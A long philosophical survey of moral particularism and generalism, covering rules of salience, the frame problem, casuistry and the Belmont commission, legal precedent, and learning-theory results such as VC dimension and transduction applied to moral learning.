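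The philosopher Andy Clark gives principles this kind of public role. In his example, which Tsu discusses, Muslim parents want their daughter excused from school activities that bring her physically close to boys, and the head teacher would rather let the girl decide. Clark thinks the two sides can make progress only if each states the principles behind its position. Tsu objects that people often explain themselves through stories or the details of their own circumstances, and that the parents might tell a parable from scripture. Even if Clark is right about how to settle disagreements, it doesn't follow that either side needed principles to reach its original verdict.

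### Rules for noticing

People can weigh only the moral considerations they notice, and Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, argues that noticing them requires rules. Under Kant's test, a person considers whether she could will that everyone act on her maxim, the principle she is acting on. If she hasn't noticed that what she is about to say is a lie, her maxim will not mention lying, and a deceitful act may pass the test. Herman therefore holds that before applying the test, people need "rules of moral salience", which direct their attention to features such as lying, stealing and helping but don't prescribe actions.

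Tsu objects that no rule of salience mentions yellow shoelaces, although their colour matters if a man has promised his girlfriend to wear them on a date. Herman could reply that the rule about promises covers the shoelaces, since they matter because of a promise, as the plaid cap does. Tsu answers that a man who takes promises seriously might still forget the shoelaces after a long day, and put them on as soon as she reminded him. This shows that having the rule is not enough to make him notice the shoelaces, but not that he could have noticed them without it.

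Tsu's other objection is that the rules have exceptions. Lying does not seem morally salient in a game of bluff, nor does the pain of a needle when a nurse takes blood. Herman accepts that there are exceptions, because the rules have to be simple enough to guide people. Tsu concludes that the rules could lead to "moral hallucination", in which people see moral significance where there is none. This seems too harsh. A smoke alarm is still useful even if burnt toast can set it off. And a player who notices that an opponent is lying, then remembers that the game allows it, has not hallucinated.

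Tsu prefers McDowell's explanation, which relies on the shared form of life that McDowell also used to explain rule-following. Just as people who are competent with the concept of an assertion can tell when someone is making one, people who are competent with the concept of moral salience can tell what is salient. This is a possible alternative to Herman's rules, but it explains little about how the ability works.

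### The frame problem

Tsu also argues that if people noticed what matters by applying rules with all the exceptions written in, they would never finish. When he promises to meet his wife for dinner, it doesn't cross his mind to check whether anyone coerced him. He also denies that his mind goes through the exceptions unconsciously, because it would then face the frame problem, the difficulty of selecting what is relevant by rule. Daniel Dennett illustrated this problem with robots that had to get a wagon out of a room before a bomb on it exploded. One was still working out the consequences of moving the wagon, including that the walls would not change colour, when the bomb went off. The next was instructed to ignore irrelevant consequences, and was still listing them when the bomb went off.

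People are rarely paralysed in this way, so they presumably do not check an endless list. But someone can follow a rule with exceptions without checking for each one. A driver stops at a red light without first checking whether a police officer is waving him through, though he would respond if one were. Moral rules might work the same way, with each exception affecting a judgment only when something brings it to the person's attention.

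Particularists also have to explain how a wise person notices the right things. Tsu says that only a few of the endlessly many potentially relevant features are present on any occasion, and that a wise person needs to be sensitive only to those. An experienced art critic similarly notices what matters in a painting. This is plausible, but every scene also contains countless features that don't matter, and the frame problem is how to tell them from the ones that do.

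Tsu describes the frame problem as a difficulty for AI and not for people. It was a difficulty for programs that searched through explicit facts and rules. Large language models, which learn from examples, now routinely pick out what is relevant in a situation without such a search. This supports Tsu's view that finding what matters does not require exhaustive checking. But a system that works without it may still have learned something that works like a rule.

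### What the experience of judging can show

Particularists often appeal to what moral judgment is like for the person who makes it. Tsu says that we do not infer that a joke is funny from a rule about jokes, and that someone with the right sensitivities simply sees that torturing a kitten is cruel. He quotes Philip Stratton-Lake, a philosopher with Kantian sympathies, who finds it "artificial" to suppose that we implicitly infer our judgments from rules, since none of us think we judge this way or can get ourselves to believe that we should.

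Such reports are good evidence that people rarely deduce their verdicts consciously from principles, but poor evidence about what causes those verdicts, because several different causes would produce the same experience. The kitten's treatment should strike people as cruel at once if McDowell is right, but also if Väyrynen is right about habitual inference, or if people tacitly know a principle. Similarly, a reader who notices the error in "The children was late" does not feel that she is applying a rule.

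Experience alone does not even show whether people perceive wrongness. Werner imagines two people watching a cat burn, one of whom lacks the normal emotional response to another creature's feelings. Their experiences would almost certainly differ, and Werner thinks the best explanation is that only one of them perceives wrongness. But they might both see the same thing and differ only in how they feel about it.

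Experts' reports about their own methods are no more decisive. The Dreyfus brothers thought that an expert who has to state her rules falls back on the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses. If experts can be mistaken about which rules guide them, they can presumably also be mistaken when they say that none do. Faraci's animatronic cat is a better kind of test, because we change the scene and see whether the onlooker's verdict changes, without relying on her account of her own thinking.

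### Whether there is any structure for a skill to track

Chess players improve with practice partly because knights always move in the same way, and critics of particularism doubt that moral judgment could be a skill if morality contained nothing comparable. McKeever and Ridge were the first to describe this as the problem of a flat moral landscape, where shoelaces matter as much as pain. Roger Crisp objects that an extreme particularist cannot explain why causing serious harm matters so often, while the fact that it was caused on a Tuesday never does.

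In *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*, Tuck (2025) says that particularists' attempts to supply landmarks have failed, including Dancy's proposal that some features are reasons by default, but that the critics ask for too much. Particularists believe in an unlimited number of moral truths, so he suggests that their landscape is more like a towel, with texture everywhere, than a mirror. Nobody can know its overall shape, and in his view nobody needs to, because every decision is local. To judge the driver, one has to see that the promise, the cyclist and the twelve patients matter here, and compare their weights. Tuck says that we learn how strong reasons are by comparing them, and that we simply accept that there are reasons.

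This may explain how someone could make a single decision without a map, but a skill has to work in more than one situation. A walker in thick fog can get down an unfamiliar mountain by feeling the slope under her feet, because slopes work the same way on all mountains. If each moral situation were unlike every other, practice in one would not help in the next. Tuck objects to explaining moral knowledge by comparison with past cases. He argues that this cannot explain how people knew anything before they had cases to compare, or how they judge a situation entirely unlike the earlier ones. His own account has a similar gap, since it doesn't explain why experienced people weigh reasons better than beginners do.

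Particularists could fill the gap without accepting principles. The motorcyclist's skill depends on regularities in the ground that she need not know about, and moral skill might similarly depend on the fact that pain usually matters and shoelaces hardly ever do. Tuck accepts that some features matter often and others rarely, and rejects only "always" and "never". A learner could pick up these frequencies from experience. They would not be moral principles, because how often pain matters does not explain why it matters in any given case. But a judge who had learned only frequencies would be less reliable in places where different things usually matter. Even in familiar places, she would need some way to recognise the unusual case in which a shoelace matters.

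## What past cases teach, in moral reasoning and in law

Dancy thinks moral experience sharpens judgment, much as repairing many engines makes a mechanic better at finding the next fault. But if a feature may count differently in the next case, as he and other holists think, it is unclear what anyone can learn from a settled case.

Nate Jackson's *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) discusses an example Dancy used to raise the difficulty. Suppose a careless trustee lets a collector take part of an orphan's estate for too little money, and the trustee keeps the money himself. When the orphan grows up and asks for his property, the collector seems to have some moral obligation to return it. Someone might argue that Britain should likewise return the Elgin Marbles, which Lord Elgin took from Athens when the Ottomans ruled it. Dancy considers this a reasonable way to argue.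 But the orphan's story leaves most things out, and some of them, such as the two centuries that have passed, may matter in the case of the Marbles. We could be sure the story was a reliable guide only if we already knew everything that matters about the Marbles, and then we would not need the story.

### Seeing a principle in a case

One solution is that the orphan's case reveals a principle. Ross, in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), thought that particular promises reveal the principle about promises in this way. He called this "intuitive induction", as Schwind (2017) explains in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*. Ordinary induction gets stronger as cases accumulate. In intuitive induction, the cases are more like diagrams in a geometry lesson, where a pupil who sees the point doesn't need more diagrams to confirm it.

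On this view, the orphan's case might show that acquiring a thing without its owner's proper consent always counts in favour of returning it. We could apply that to the Marbles without knowing everything else about them, because other considerations might outweigh it but could not cancel it. Holists would reply that other considerations can cancel it.

Ross supports epistemic generalists less than one might expect. If people recognise that a particular act is prima facie right before they arrive at the principle, that recognition cannot depend on the principle. He adds that this recognition can also lead them to the opinion that the act is actually right, apparently without using the principle.

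There is also some doubt about what people see when a principle strikes them as obvious. *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium* (Lerner and Leslie, 2013) reviews experiments on what linguists call generics, sentences such as "Ducks lay eggs", which is true although male ducks do not. People often also accept "All ducks lay eggs", which is false. In one experiment, adults accepted false universal statements 78% of the time when most of the kind had the feature, as with tigers and stripes, and 51% of the time when only a minority had it, as with lions and manes. Ignorance does not fully explain this, because participants accepted the universal statement on 19% of trials even when they had just said correctly that one sex lacks the feature.

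These sentences were not about morality, but Lerner and Leslie argue that the effect extends to moral sentences, so that people accept "Lying is always wrong" because "Lying is wrong" is true. Their evidence is indirect. In a study by Jay Van Bavel and colleagues, for example, when people evaluated an act morally rather than practically, their evaluations were more closely related to whether they would require or prohibit it universally. Lerner and Leslie conclude that when a universal principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, the principle's plausibility is not a good enough reason to give up the judgment.

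If they are right, Ross's principles are in doubt too. He thought it self-evident that *any* fulfilment of a promise is prima facie right, but people may see only that keeping promises is right-making, which Leibowitz would call a normic statement. This would not help epistemic particularists much. Lerner and Leslie think that the moral principles children acquire are almost certainly generic, and a generic principle is a hedged principle.

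### Reminders

Dancy's own solution, in *Moral Reasons*, is to treat a principle as a reminder of the sort of importance a feature can have in suitable circumstances. The orphan's case reminds us that it can matter how a collector came by his property, and we then look at the Marbles to see whether it matters there. Someone with a lot of experience, real or imagined, has a long checklist of such reminders. Unlike the checklist that McKeever and Ridge attribute to the wise, it need not be complete, and no verdict follows from it.

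In *A Particularist Account of Moral Principles*, Kuusela responds to several objections Rebecca Stangl has made to this proposal. One is that almost anything can matter in suitable circumstances. Folding one's hands three times in an hour could be brave, perhaps as a signal to fellow prisoners, so the checklist would need a reminder about folding hands as well as one about bravery. Another is that even if a feature can matter, that is little reason to think it does matter in the case at hand. A third is that no later case could refute a reminder, since a single case is enough to show that the feature can matter.

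Kuusela replies that people may get the idea for a principle from one case but must test it against others. He counts "Lying is wrong" as true if lies are generally wrong because they are lies. "Actions done on a Tuesday are wrong" fails this test, although one could invent a case that fits it. The purpose of the test is to understand what lying does to people, not to count cases. For instance, lying misleads people about their options and so makes their goals harder to pursue. Sometimes one clear case is enough. A person who thought bullying harmlessly toughened children may change her mind about bullying in general after seeing what it does to one child.

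On this account, we can learn from a case a hedged principle and some idea of why it holds, which is much more than learning that a feature can matter. Kuusela can still call his view particularist because he thinks such principles help moral thought but aren't necessary for it. He would then need to explain how someone without any such principles could tell which of Dancy's endless possible reminders deserve attention.

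### Imagination and moral education

Jackson argues that cases can teach people something even when they reveal no new feature. His main example is the biblical story of King David, who slept with Bathsheba and sent her husband, Uriah, to the front line to die. The prophet Nathan then told David about a rich man with many flocks who took a poor man's only lamb, which the poor man had loved like a daughter, and served it to a guest. David was furious and demanded that the rich man be punished. Nathan replied, "You are the man." Jackson points out that David already knew how powerful he was and how vulnerable Uriah was, since he had taken advantage of both. In Jackson's view, the story gave David a new way to organise what he knew. He had perhaps thought of his behaviour as normal for a king, and now he saw it as theft.

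Jackson bases this on the philosopher John Dewey's account of imagination, in which a new vision comes from seeing "old things in new relations". Jackson also imagines a twelve-year-old boy whose grandfather decides to stop chemotherapy. The boy has always heard the illness described as a fight, so he thinks his grandfather is giving up. His parents tell him stories in which death is an uncertain moment on a journey, and he begins to see that the decision might be brave.

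David's case is weaker evidence against Dancy than Jackson thinks. David knew that Uriah was vulnerable, but he may not have seen that this counted against what he did, which is what Dancy's reminders are about. A generalist can also say that David already accepted a principle against robbing the weak, and that Nathan got him to apply it before he realised he was condemning himself. The grandfather's case fits Jackson's account better, but it raises the question of how the boy should choose between the fight and the journey. Jackson says the boy can test the two descriptions and see which is stronger. But a description can be coherent and still wrong, as David's view of his royal privileges may have been.

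If cases train people's attention, particularists also have to explain how this training begins. Brad Hooker doubts that they will ever give an adequate account of moral education. In *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education* (2016), Jackson notes that Hooker does not elaborate, but agrees that Dancy says too little about the subject. He draws on Dewey's idea that habits affect what people notice. A person who walks and a person who uses a wheelchair will notice different things about the same street, and neither needs a rule to do so. Jackson thinks that children can acquire moral habits in a similar way. His daughter and other children at their church raised money to buy livestock for poor families, which involved finding out what the families needed and which animals would help. With enough such experience, and with other people questioning or confirming their judgments,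 children may start to notice need elsewhere.

David Bakhurst, another philosopher sympathetic to particularism, approaches the problem by asking how we want our children to turn out. In his example of how a child might learn about justice, she is told that it is only fair to divide a pie equally among everyone at the table. Then somebody asks whether people who have bigger appetites or especially like pie should get more. As she thinks about these questions, she may refine the original example, or even decide that equal slices were not fair after all.

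Jackson and Bakhurst make it plausible that a child can begin without exceptionless principles. But the lesson about the pie starts with something very like a hedged principle, and a habit of noticing need might involve a tacit grasp of one. Lerner and Leslie quote a review of research on moral development which concluded that adults seldom state the general rules behind their prohibitions, so children often have to infer them. Particularists dispute the review's assumption that children end up with rules.

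### The violinist

People may argue that a new case is like an old one without extracting anything general from the old one. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971) contains a famous example. Thomson grants for the sake of argument that a foetus is a person from conception. She then asks the reader to imagine waking up connected to an unconscious violinist. He has a fatal kidney disease, and only you have the right blood type to help, so a society of music lovers has kidnapped you and plugged his circulatory system into yours. He will recover if you stay connected for nine months and die if you unplug yourself now. Thomson expects readers to agree that staying would be very kind, but that you don't have to stay.

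The story is a counterexample to the principle that one person's right to life always outweighs another's right to decide what happens to her own body. For this purpose it doesn't matter how closely the story resembles pregnancy, because one exception is enough to refute the principle. But people also use the story to argue by analogy about pregnancy resulting from rape:

1. You may disconnect yourself from the violinist.
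2. Ending a pregnancy that resulted from rape is like disconnecting yourself in every respect that matters.
3. So a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape.

In both cases, one person needs another's body for months in order to live, and the second person never agreed to this. But the violinist is a stranger, whereas the foetus is the woman's biological child. You would let the violinist die of his disease, but some methods of abortion kill the foetus directly. You would also have to stay in bed, which most pregnant women don't have to do.

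Someone who defends the second premise can test these differences by changing the story. Suppose the violinist is a half-brother you have never met. If you may still unplug yourself, being related to him does not by itself oblige you to stay. Many people would be less sure that you may free yourself if the only way were to cut him to pieces, which suggests that the method matters. Thomson considers a violinist who needs your kidneys for only an hour, and thinks that you ought to let him use them although he has no right to them. Each test yields a verdict on another imaginary case, and none needs a principle as a premise.

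The defender relies on something more general when she applies the results to pregnancy. A holist has to allow that kinship might matter in pregnancy even if it doesn't in the violinist's case, so the defender has to assume that it counts the same way in both. She may be able to explain why, perhaps by saying that needing somebody's body to survive does not give a person a right to use it. Thomson says roughly this, and it is a principle. If the defender cannot explain her assumption, she may just be struck by the likeness between the cases, as people are by a likeness between two faces, but then she has little to say to an opponent who sees a difference.

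Jackson also cites Joseph Spino's warning that if an imaginary case is easier to judge than the real one, this may be a sign that the two differ morally. For example, many people are confident about the violinist case but unsure about abortion.

Generalists often claim that analogies always depend on principles. Wright, in *Dreams and Formulas*, quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who thinks that nobody can pick out the relevant similarities between legal cases without some prior general understanding. Wright is not convinced that this is true of every analogy or every intuition. He imagines a judge in Solomon's position, with two women who both claim to be a child's mother. One is willing to give up her claim for the child's sake, and the judge, moved by this, awards her the child. A principle that fits his decision is easy to write, but he may not have thought of one, and the principle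 might not move him.

This shows that the judge need not consciously use a principle, but Posner could reply that the judge must already have understood that such a sacrifice bears on custody. Marcello Guarini has also considered how a neural network might treat the violinist case. He argues that contributory principles help explain how people compare cases. A learner might also use transduction, going directly from old cases to a new one without settling on a rule for all cases.

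### Precedent

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a precedent is a court's decision on a disputed point of law, which later courts must either follow or distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives an example. A trustee wrongly gives away property that he was holding for someone else. The woman who receives it acts in good faith but pays nothing, and the court orders her to return it. In a later case, another recipient has also paid nothing, but she has since used the property as security for a loan. The court may distinguish the precedent and let her keep the property because she relied on the gift.

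On one view, the first court laid down a rule that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, and has not paid for it, must return it, and the second court then narrowed that rule. This view must explain why lower courts, which cannot overrule a higher court, may narrow its rules. The rule is also often unclear, because judgments rarely state one precisely. In one famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer that contained a decomposing snail, and the court ruled that the manufacturer could be liable to her. The rule might cover drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless.

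In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), Grant Lamond argues that they do not. He holds that the first court decides how the reasons balance in the case before it, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. A later court may reach a different result because of new facts, but not because of facts that were already present in the first case. McBride, in *No Reasons* (2018), argues that Lamond misdescribes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's rule-based account in important ways.

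The philosopher John Horty has shown that the two views are closer than they seem. According to Raz, who drew on earlier work by A. W. B. Simpson, a later court may change a rule only by adding restrictions to it, and the narrowed rule must still give the original result in every earlier case that relied on it. Horty compares this with a version of Lamond's view on which each decision ranks the reasons that led to it above the reasons on the losing side, and later decisions must be consistent with these rankings. He proves that both accounts allow exactly the same decisions. The trust example illustrates why:

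| Why the second recipient might keep the property | If precedents are rules | If precedents rank reasons |
|---|---|---|
| She relied on the gift. | The court may add "unless the recipient relied on the gift", because the first recipient would still lose. | The court may rank reliance above the beneficiary's reasons, because the first court did not have to weigh it. |
| She acted in good faith. | The court may not add "unless the recipient acted in good faith", because the first recipient would then have won. | The court may not rank good faith above the beneficiary's reasons, because the first court ranked it below them. |

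We cannot tell from the courts' decisions alone whether the judges were narrowing rules or comparing reasons. Similarly, when a person adjusts her moral judgments from case to case, we may not be able to tell from her verdicts alone whether she relies on principles.

Horty's result supports moral particularism less than it may seem to. His basic model assumes that each kind of fact always favours the same side and that a ranking made in one case carries over to the next. Moral holists reject both assumptions. Courts can make the second true by agreeing to treat earlier rankings as settled, even when they think the earlier court was mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that individuals do not normally treat their own past decisions this way. If a woman comes to think she was wrong to excuse a friend's lie last year, she has no reason to excuse a similar lie today just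 to be consistent.

Legal practice can also create the regularities that lawyers later rely on. Kellogg, in *The Snake and the Roundabout*, imagines a crash in an early English roundabout, before any rule about who should give way. The lawyers could argue about almost anything, including that one driver was late for church and the other was carrying scandalous books. Once drivers had got used to giving way to traffic already in the roundabout, and the law had adopted this as a rule, those facts no longer mattered. Kellogg concludes that particularism and generalism describe different stages of moral inquiry. This is convincing for roundabouts, where drivers need a shared rule and more than one would work, but less so for torturing cats, which was presumably wrong before anyone made a rule against it.

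### The commission that agreed on cases

Casuistry is a method of moral reasoning that starts from clear cases and works towards harder ones by comparison. It flourished among Catholic theologians in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and later got a reputation for making excuses. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), partly because of their experience with a US national commission on the ethics of research involving human subjects. Congress created the commission in 1974, and Jonsen was a member and Toulmin a consultant.

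The members of the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects came from different professions and had different religious and philosophical views. Jonsen and Toulmin report that the members still largely agreed about which kinds of research were acceptable, but gave different reasons and appealed to different principles when they explained why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the members were surer of their shared judgments about cases than of any principles that were supposed to support them.

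If a Catholic and a utilitarian both know that an experiment on children is wrong, but give incompatible principles as their reasons, at least one of them knows it without deriving it from a true principle of that kind. They may still share more modest principles. Both presumably think that a risk to a child counts against an experiment and that a likely benefit to the same child counts in its favour. They could agree on these contributory principles but disagree about the theory that explains them. Committee members may also accept a recommendation as a compromise without believing it is right.

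The same commission wrote the *Belmont Report* (1979), which names three basic principles for research: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Congress had asked the commission to identify such principles, so the report is not evidence that the members needed them to judge particular experiments. The principles are general enough for people with very different moral theories to accept.

Courts and commissions write down their reasons because other people have to apply their decisions and may want to challenge them. Someone who privately judges that a friend has behaved badly doesn't need to write down her reasons, so she may know that he has without being able to produce anything like a judicial opinion. But written reasons also let a judge who is unsure whether a precedent applies look up which facts the earlier court thought important. An individual has to remember what mattered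 in her own past judgments. If she remembers only that she once condemned a broken promise, and has forgotten what was bad about it, she cannot tell whether the differences between that case and a new one matter.

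## What learning theory proves about moving from old cases to new ones

Someone who remembers what mattered in all her past cases still has to use them to judge the next one. Learning theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science, studies this step. Learning theorists treat a case as a list of features and a verdict as a label, and try to work out when a learner who has seen some labelled cases can reliably label new ones. Their results bear on how much a moral learner has to assume in advance and whether she has to arrive at a rule.

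### Eight situations and 256 tables

Suppose a child's parents describe acts by three yes-or-no features: whether a promise is broken, whether a life is saved, and whether many lives are lost. This gives eight possible situations. A complete verdict table marks each situation as right (which includes merely permissible) or wrong, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible tables.

The parents give verdicts on five situations. An act with none of the features is right, and so is saving a life without breaking a promise. The other three verdicts match the stages of the driver's story. Breaking a promise is wrong, breaking it and saving a life is right, and breaking it and saving a life while many others die is wrong. The parents give no verdict on the remaining three situations, so eight tables still fit.

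Each remaining situation is labeled right in four of the eight tables and wrong in the other four. If the child guesses all three verdicts, her guesses are all correct under one table, all mistaken under another, and partly correct under the other six. The five verdicts alone give her no reason to prefer one guess over another.

Now suppose she assumes that each feature has a fixed weight. It always adds or subtracts the same number of points, and an act is wrong if its total exceeds a certain threshold. She does not know the weights, the threshold, or even which features count against an act. Only three of the eight tables are consistent with this assumption:

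| | Table A | Table B | Table C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many lives lost, nothing else | wrong | wrong | right |
| Life saved, many lives lost | wrong | right | right |
| Promise broken, many lives lost | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Points that would produce the table (promise broken, life saved, many lives lost) | 2, −2, 10 | 2, −2, 2 | 4, −2, 2 |
| Threshold | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In all three tables, breaking a promise is wrong when many lives are lost and none is saved. The child can see why without calculating any weights. Breaking a promise to save a life was right, but it was wrong when many others also died, so their deaths must count against an act. Breaking a promise is already wrong without those deaths, and adding something that counts against a wrong act cannot make it right. In this example, she would be left with the same three tables if she assumed only that each feature always counts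 in the same direction.

Her assumption is an inductive bias, since it makes her prefer three of the eight tables to the other five. Her choice of features is also part of the bias. If she also kept track of whether it was Tuesday, there would be sixteen situations, and 2,048 tables would fit the same five verdicts.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use a similar example to illustrate theorems that the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s. The task is to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. Wolpert concluded that all learning methods are equivalent on average. Scientists often choose between methods by testing them on held-back examples. On Wolpert's view, they would have as much formal justification for choosing the method that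 did worst as for choosing the one that did best.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion. The average treats every possible table as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that nobody can learn from examples. They accept the weaker claim that no method using only examples succeeds in every situation where some other method would. Any such method has a bias that suits it to only some situations. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies this to the scientists, whose preference for testing on held-back examples must correspond to a bias about which patterns are likely.

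A learner can still be justified relative to her bias. If verdicts follow fixed weights, the child has good reason to call the new act wrong, and a method that chose the table with the most mistakes would be bad. But as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) puts it, no bias has an "absolute" justification, one that would hold in every situation.

The need for a bias means that examples are never enough, which may seem to favour generalists, but it does not show that a good judge has a complete set of moral principles. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Elliott Sober's point that every inference from old cases to new ones requires some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. A child might rely on one assumption when she learns about promises and another when she learns about modesty. Holton's principled particularism has the same structure, with some set of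 principles for each verdict but no single set for all of them.

### When examples are enough

A bias can also be too weak to help. *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"* (Harman and Kulkarni 2009) explains a way to measure this, found by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A set of rules "shatters" a group of cases if, however someone labels those cases, at least one rule in the set fits all the labels. The VC dimension of the set is the size of the largest group it shatters.

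The set of all 256 tables shatters all eight situations, so its VC dimension is eight. A learner who allows every table will always find one that fits, so she learns nothing about the next case from finding one. Fixed-weight rules have a VC dimension of four. They shatter the group that contains the situation with no features and the three situations with exactly one, because one can set the threshold to get the first verdict and then adjust each weight separately to get the other three. They do not shatter any group of five. The gap widens quickly with more features. With twenty, the VC dimension is 21 for fixed-weight rules and 1,048,576 for the set of all tables.

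Suppose a learner always chooses, from some set of rules, one that makes the fewest mistakes on her examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1968 that if the set's VC dimension is finite, her expected error on new cases approaches that of the best rule in the set as she sees more examples. If we know the VC dimension, we can calculate in advance how many examples she needs to come within any chosen margin of that rule's error, with any chosen probability below 1. If the VC dimension is infinite, as it is when there are endlessly many possible cases and the set includes every table, no such guarantee holds.

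This gives Jackson, Pettit and Smith less than they wanted, because the learner can approach the best rule in her set even if no rule in it states what right acts have in common. The best rule may also be a poor one. A child who considers only rules with fixed weights will approach the best of those rules, but even that rule may not be very accurate.

The proof assumes that the examples and the new cases come independently from the same source, with the same probabilities. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008), in a review of *Reliable Reasoning*, give an example in which this assumption fails. A learner might find a rule that accurately predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes, but the rule would fail if the government started washing everyone's clothes. Similarly, the theorem does not guarantee that McKeever and Ridge's traveller, Wanda, will judge well in an alien culture, however many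 verdicts she learned at home, because different features may go together there.

The labels must also be correct, and a slaveholder's son learns from incorrect ones. Harman and Kulkarni (2009) mention this difficulty for juries in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*. Applying the theory to jurors would require knowing which past verdicts were correct, and they tentatively suggest that experienced judges might be able to say.

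A rule can also make few mistakes without being true. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson quote Vapnik's remark that even someone who knows how complex the true formula is often has to use a simpler one, because she has too few observations to fit the true one accurately. So people might do better with the "shockingly crude rules" that McKeever and Ridge find in them than with more accurate principles that they have too little experience to apply. That would give people a reason to use the crude rules, but not to think that those rules explain why acts are wrong.

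### What fixed weights exclude

Fixed weights let one feature outweigh another, which is all the driver's story requires, but they do not let a feature count for an act in one case and against it in another, as holists think it can. Each of the five tables the child ruled out contains such a reversal. In some, for instance, the deaths make it wrong to break a promise to save a life but right to break one when doing so saves nobody.

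The simplest case that fixed weights cannot handle has only two features. Suppose a nurse has to decide whether to give a patient a painkiller, and the only other relevant fact is whether the patient wants it. It is right to give it to a patient who wants it and to withhold it from one who does not, and wrong to do otherwise. So the act is wrong if exactly one of the two features is present, a pattern logicians call "exclusive or".

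No weights produce all of these verdicts. An act with neither feature scores zero and is right, so the threshold must be at least zero. An act with either feature alone is wrong, so each feature's weight must be greater than the threshold. The sum of the two weights must then be greater than the threshold too, so giving the patient the painkiller she wants would count as wrong.

Generalists can easily reply by describing the case differently. If the feature is whether the nurse does what the patient wants, a single fixed weight is enough. Some learning programs, called support vector machines, do something similar by adding combinations of the original features until weights can separate the positive examples from the negative ones. But Kelly and Mayo-Wilson point out that the added dimensions increase the VC dimension, though the programs can reduce it again. If the child gave every combination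 of her three features its own weight, she could reproduce any of the 256 tables, so her assumption would exclude none of them. Saying that moral features have fixed weights therefore rules out very little until one limits what can count as a feature.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar to show why some limit is needed on how features can combine. If each ingredient adds a fixed amount to the taste, a customer can assess the ingredients one at a time. But someone may love sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple separately and find them disgusting together. If every combination can have its own taste, the customer has to consider each one. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and imagining one a second would take about 34 years. Stenseke's example is about finding the best salad, but learning from past cases gets harder for the same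 reason. If every combination of moral features could have its own unpredictable verdict, childhood would be far too short to learn them all.

Holists do not have to believe anything so extreme, and a learner can allow for reversals without expecting them everywhere. She can use a method that Vapnik called structural risk minimization, which orders the rules by complexity, perhaps with fixed weights first, then rules in which pairs of features interact, and so on. She then chooses a rule by balancing how well it fits against how complex it is. Harman and Kulkarni report that with a suitable arrangement, her expected error approaches that of the best possible rule of any kind, though nobody can say in advance how many examples this will take. Such a learner would begin by treating a broken promise as always counting against an act, and give this up if she met enough exceptions.

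Examples labelled only "right" or "wrong" may not show a learner that holism is true, because they may also fit a view that gives each consideration a fixed weight. A holist thinks that a promise extracted by threats gives no reason to keep it. A learner who uses fixed weights could reach the same verdict by treating the threat as a reason to break the promise.

### From case to case without a rule

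Three tables still fit everything the child knows, but she can judge some new cases without choosing among them. If the next act she hears about is a broken promise that causes many deaths and saves no one, she can call it wrong, because it is marked wrong in all three tables. Vapnik called this transduction, in which she judges the new case directly. In induction, she would first settle on a rule for all cases and then apply it.

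*Inference to the Best Inductive Practices* (Thagard 2009) quotes an old argument for doing this from Bertrand Russell. If the men we know to have died are our evidence that Socrates is mortal, Russell thought we should argue straight from them to Socrates instead of going through "all men are mortal", because it is more probable that one man is mortal than that all men are. Similarly, if the child considers her three tables equally likely, each has a one in three chance of being correct, but she can be certain of the verdict on which they agree.

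Gilbert Harman used transduction to defend a weak form of epistemic particularism in *Moral Particularism and Transduction* (2005). His argument was roughly this:

1. A person can be justified in a conclusion that she reaches by a reliable method.
2. Transduction can be reliable, and sometimes does better than induction from the same examples.
3. Someone who uses transduction need not first accept a rule that covers all cases, even tacitly.
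4. So a person can be justified in a moral verdict without first accepting an exceptionless moral principle, even tacitly.

The conclusion is weak because it could hold even if there are true principles and many people rely on them. It also leaves open whether the person needs a hedged or contributory principle.

Harman and Kulkarni later came to doubt the argument. They conceded that someone who reasons by transduction implicitly accepts a partial generalization. After judging the new act, the child has in effect accepted a table with six verdicts filled in and two blank. Each verdict is already general, since it applies to any act with the same three features. "Breaking a promise is wrong when it costs many lives and saves none" looks much like a hedged principle, one that allows exceptions such as the bomb in the medicine box. But the child may have accepted the partial generalization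 only in reaching her verdict on the new act, so the concession does not show that she based the verdict on it.

If the learner would have had an answer whichever case came up next, anyone who listed her answers would have a rule for all eight situations. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, explains that induction and transduction are "essentially equivalent" when there is one new case and no restriction on the form of the rule. Taking in examples together with a new case and producing a verdict is mathematically the same as taking in the examples and producing a rule that gives a verdict on any case. Dughmi also reports that, when transduction is modelled this way, whatever can be learned by one method can be learned by the other. So a learner who uses transduction still needs a bias.

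The equivalence fails in general when the learner has to judge several new cases together, because her verdict on one may depend on what the others are. A postal clerk who cannot tell whether a scrawl is a 1 or a 7 may do better after seeing how the writer forms the other digits on the envelope, even if nobody tells him what those digits are. Similarly, a guest at a foreign dinner may better judge whether a remark was rude after hearing more of the conversation, even if nobody tells her which remarks were rude. Her verdict on the first remark then depends on more than that remark and her past examples. Harman and Kulkarni suggest that people who reason this way might seem inconsistent or irrational in psychological experiments when they are not.

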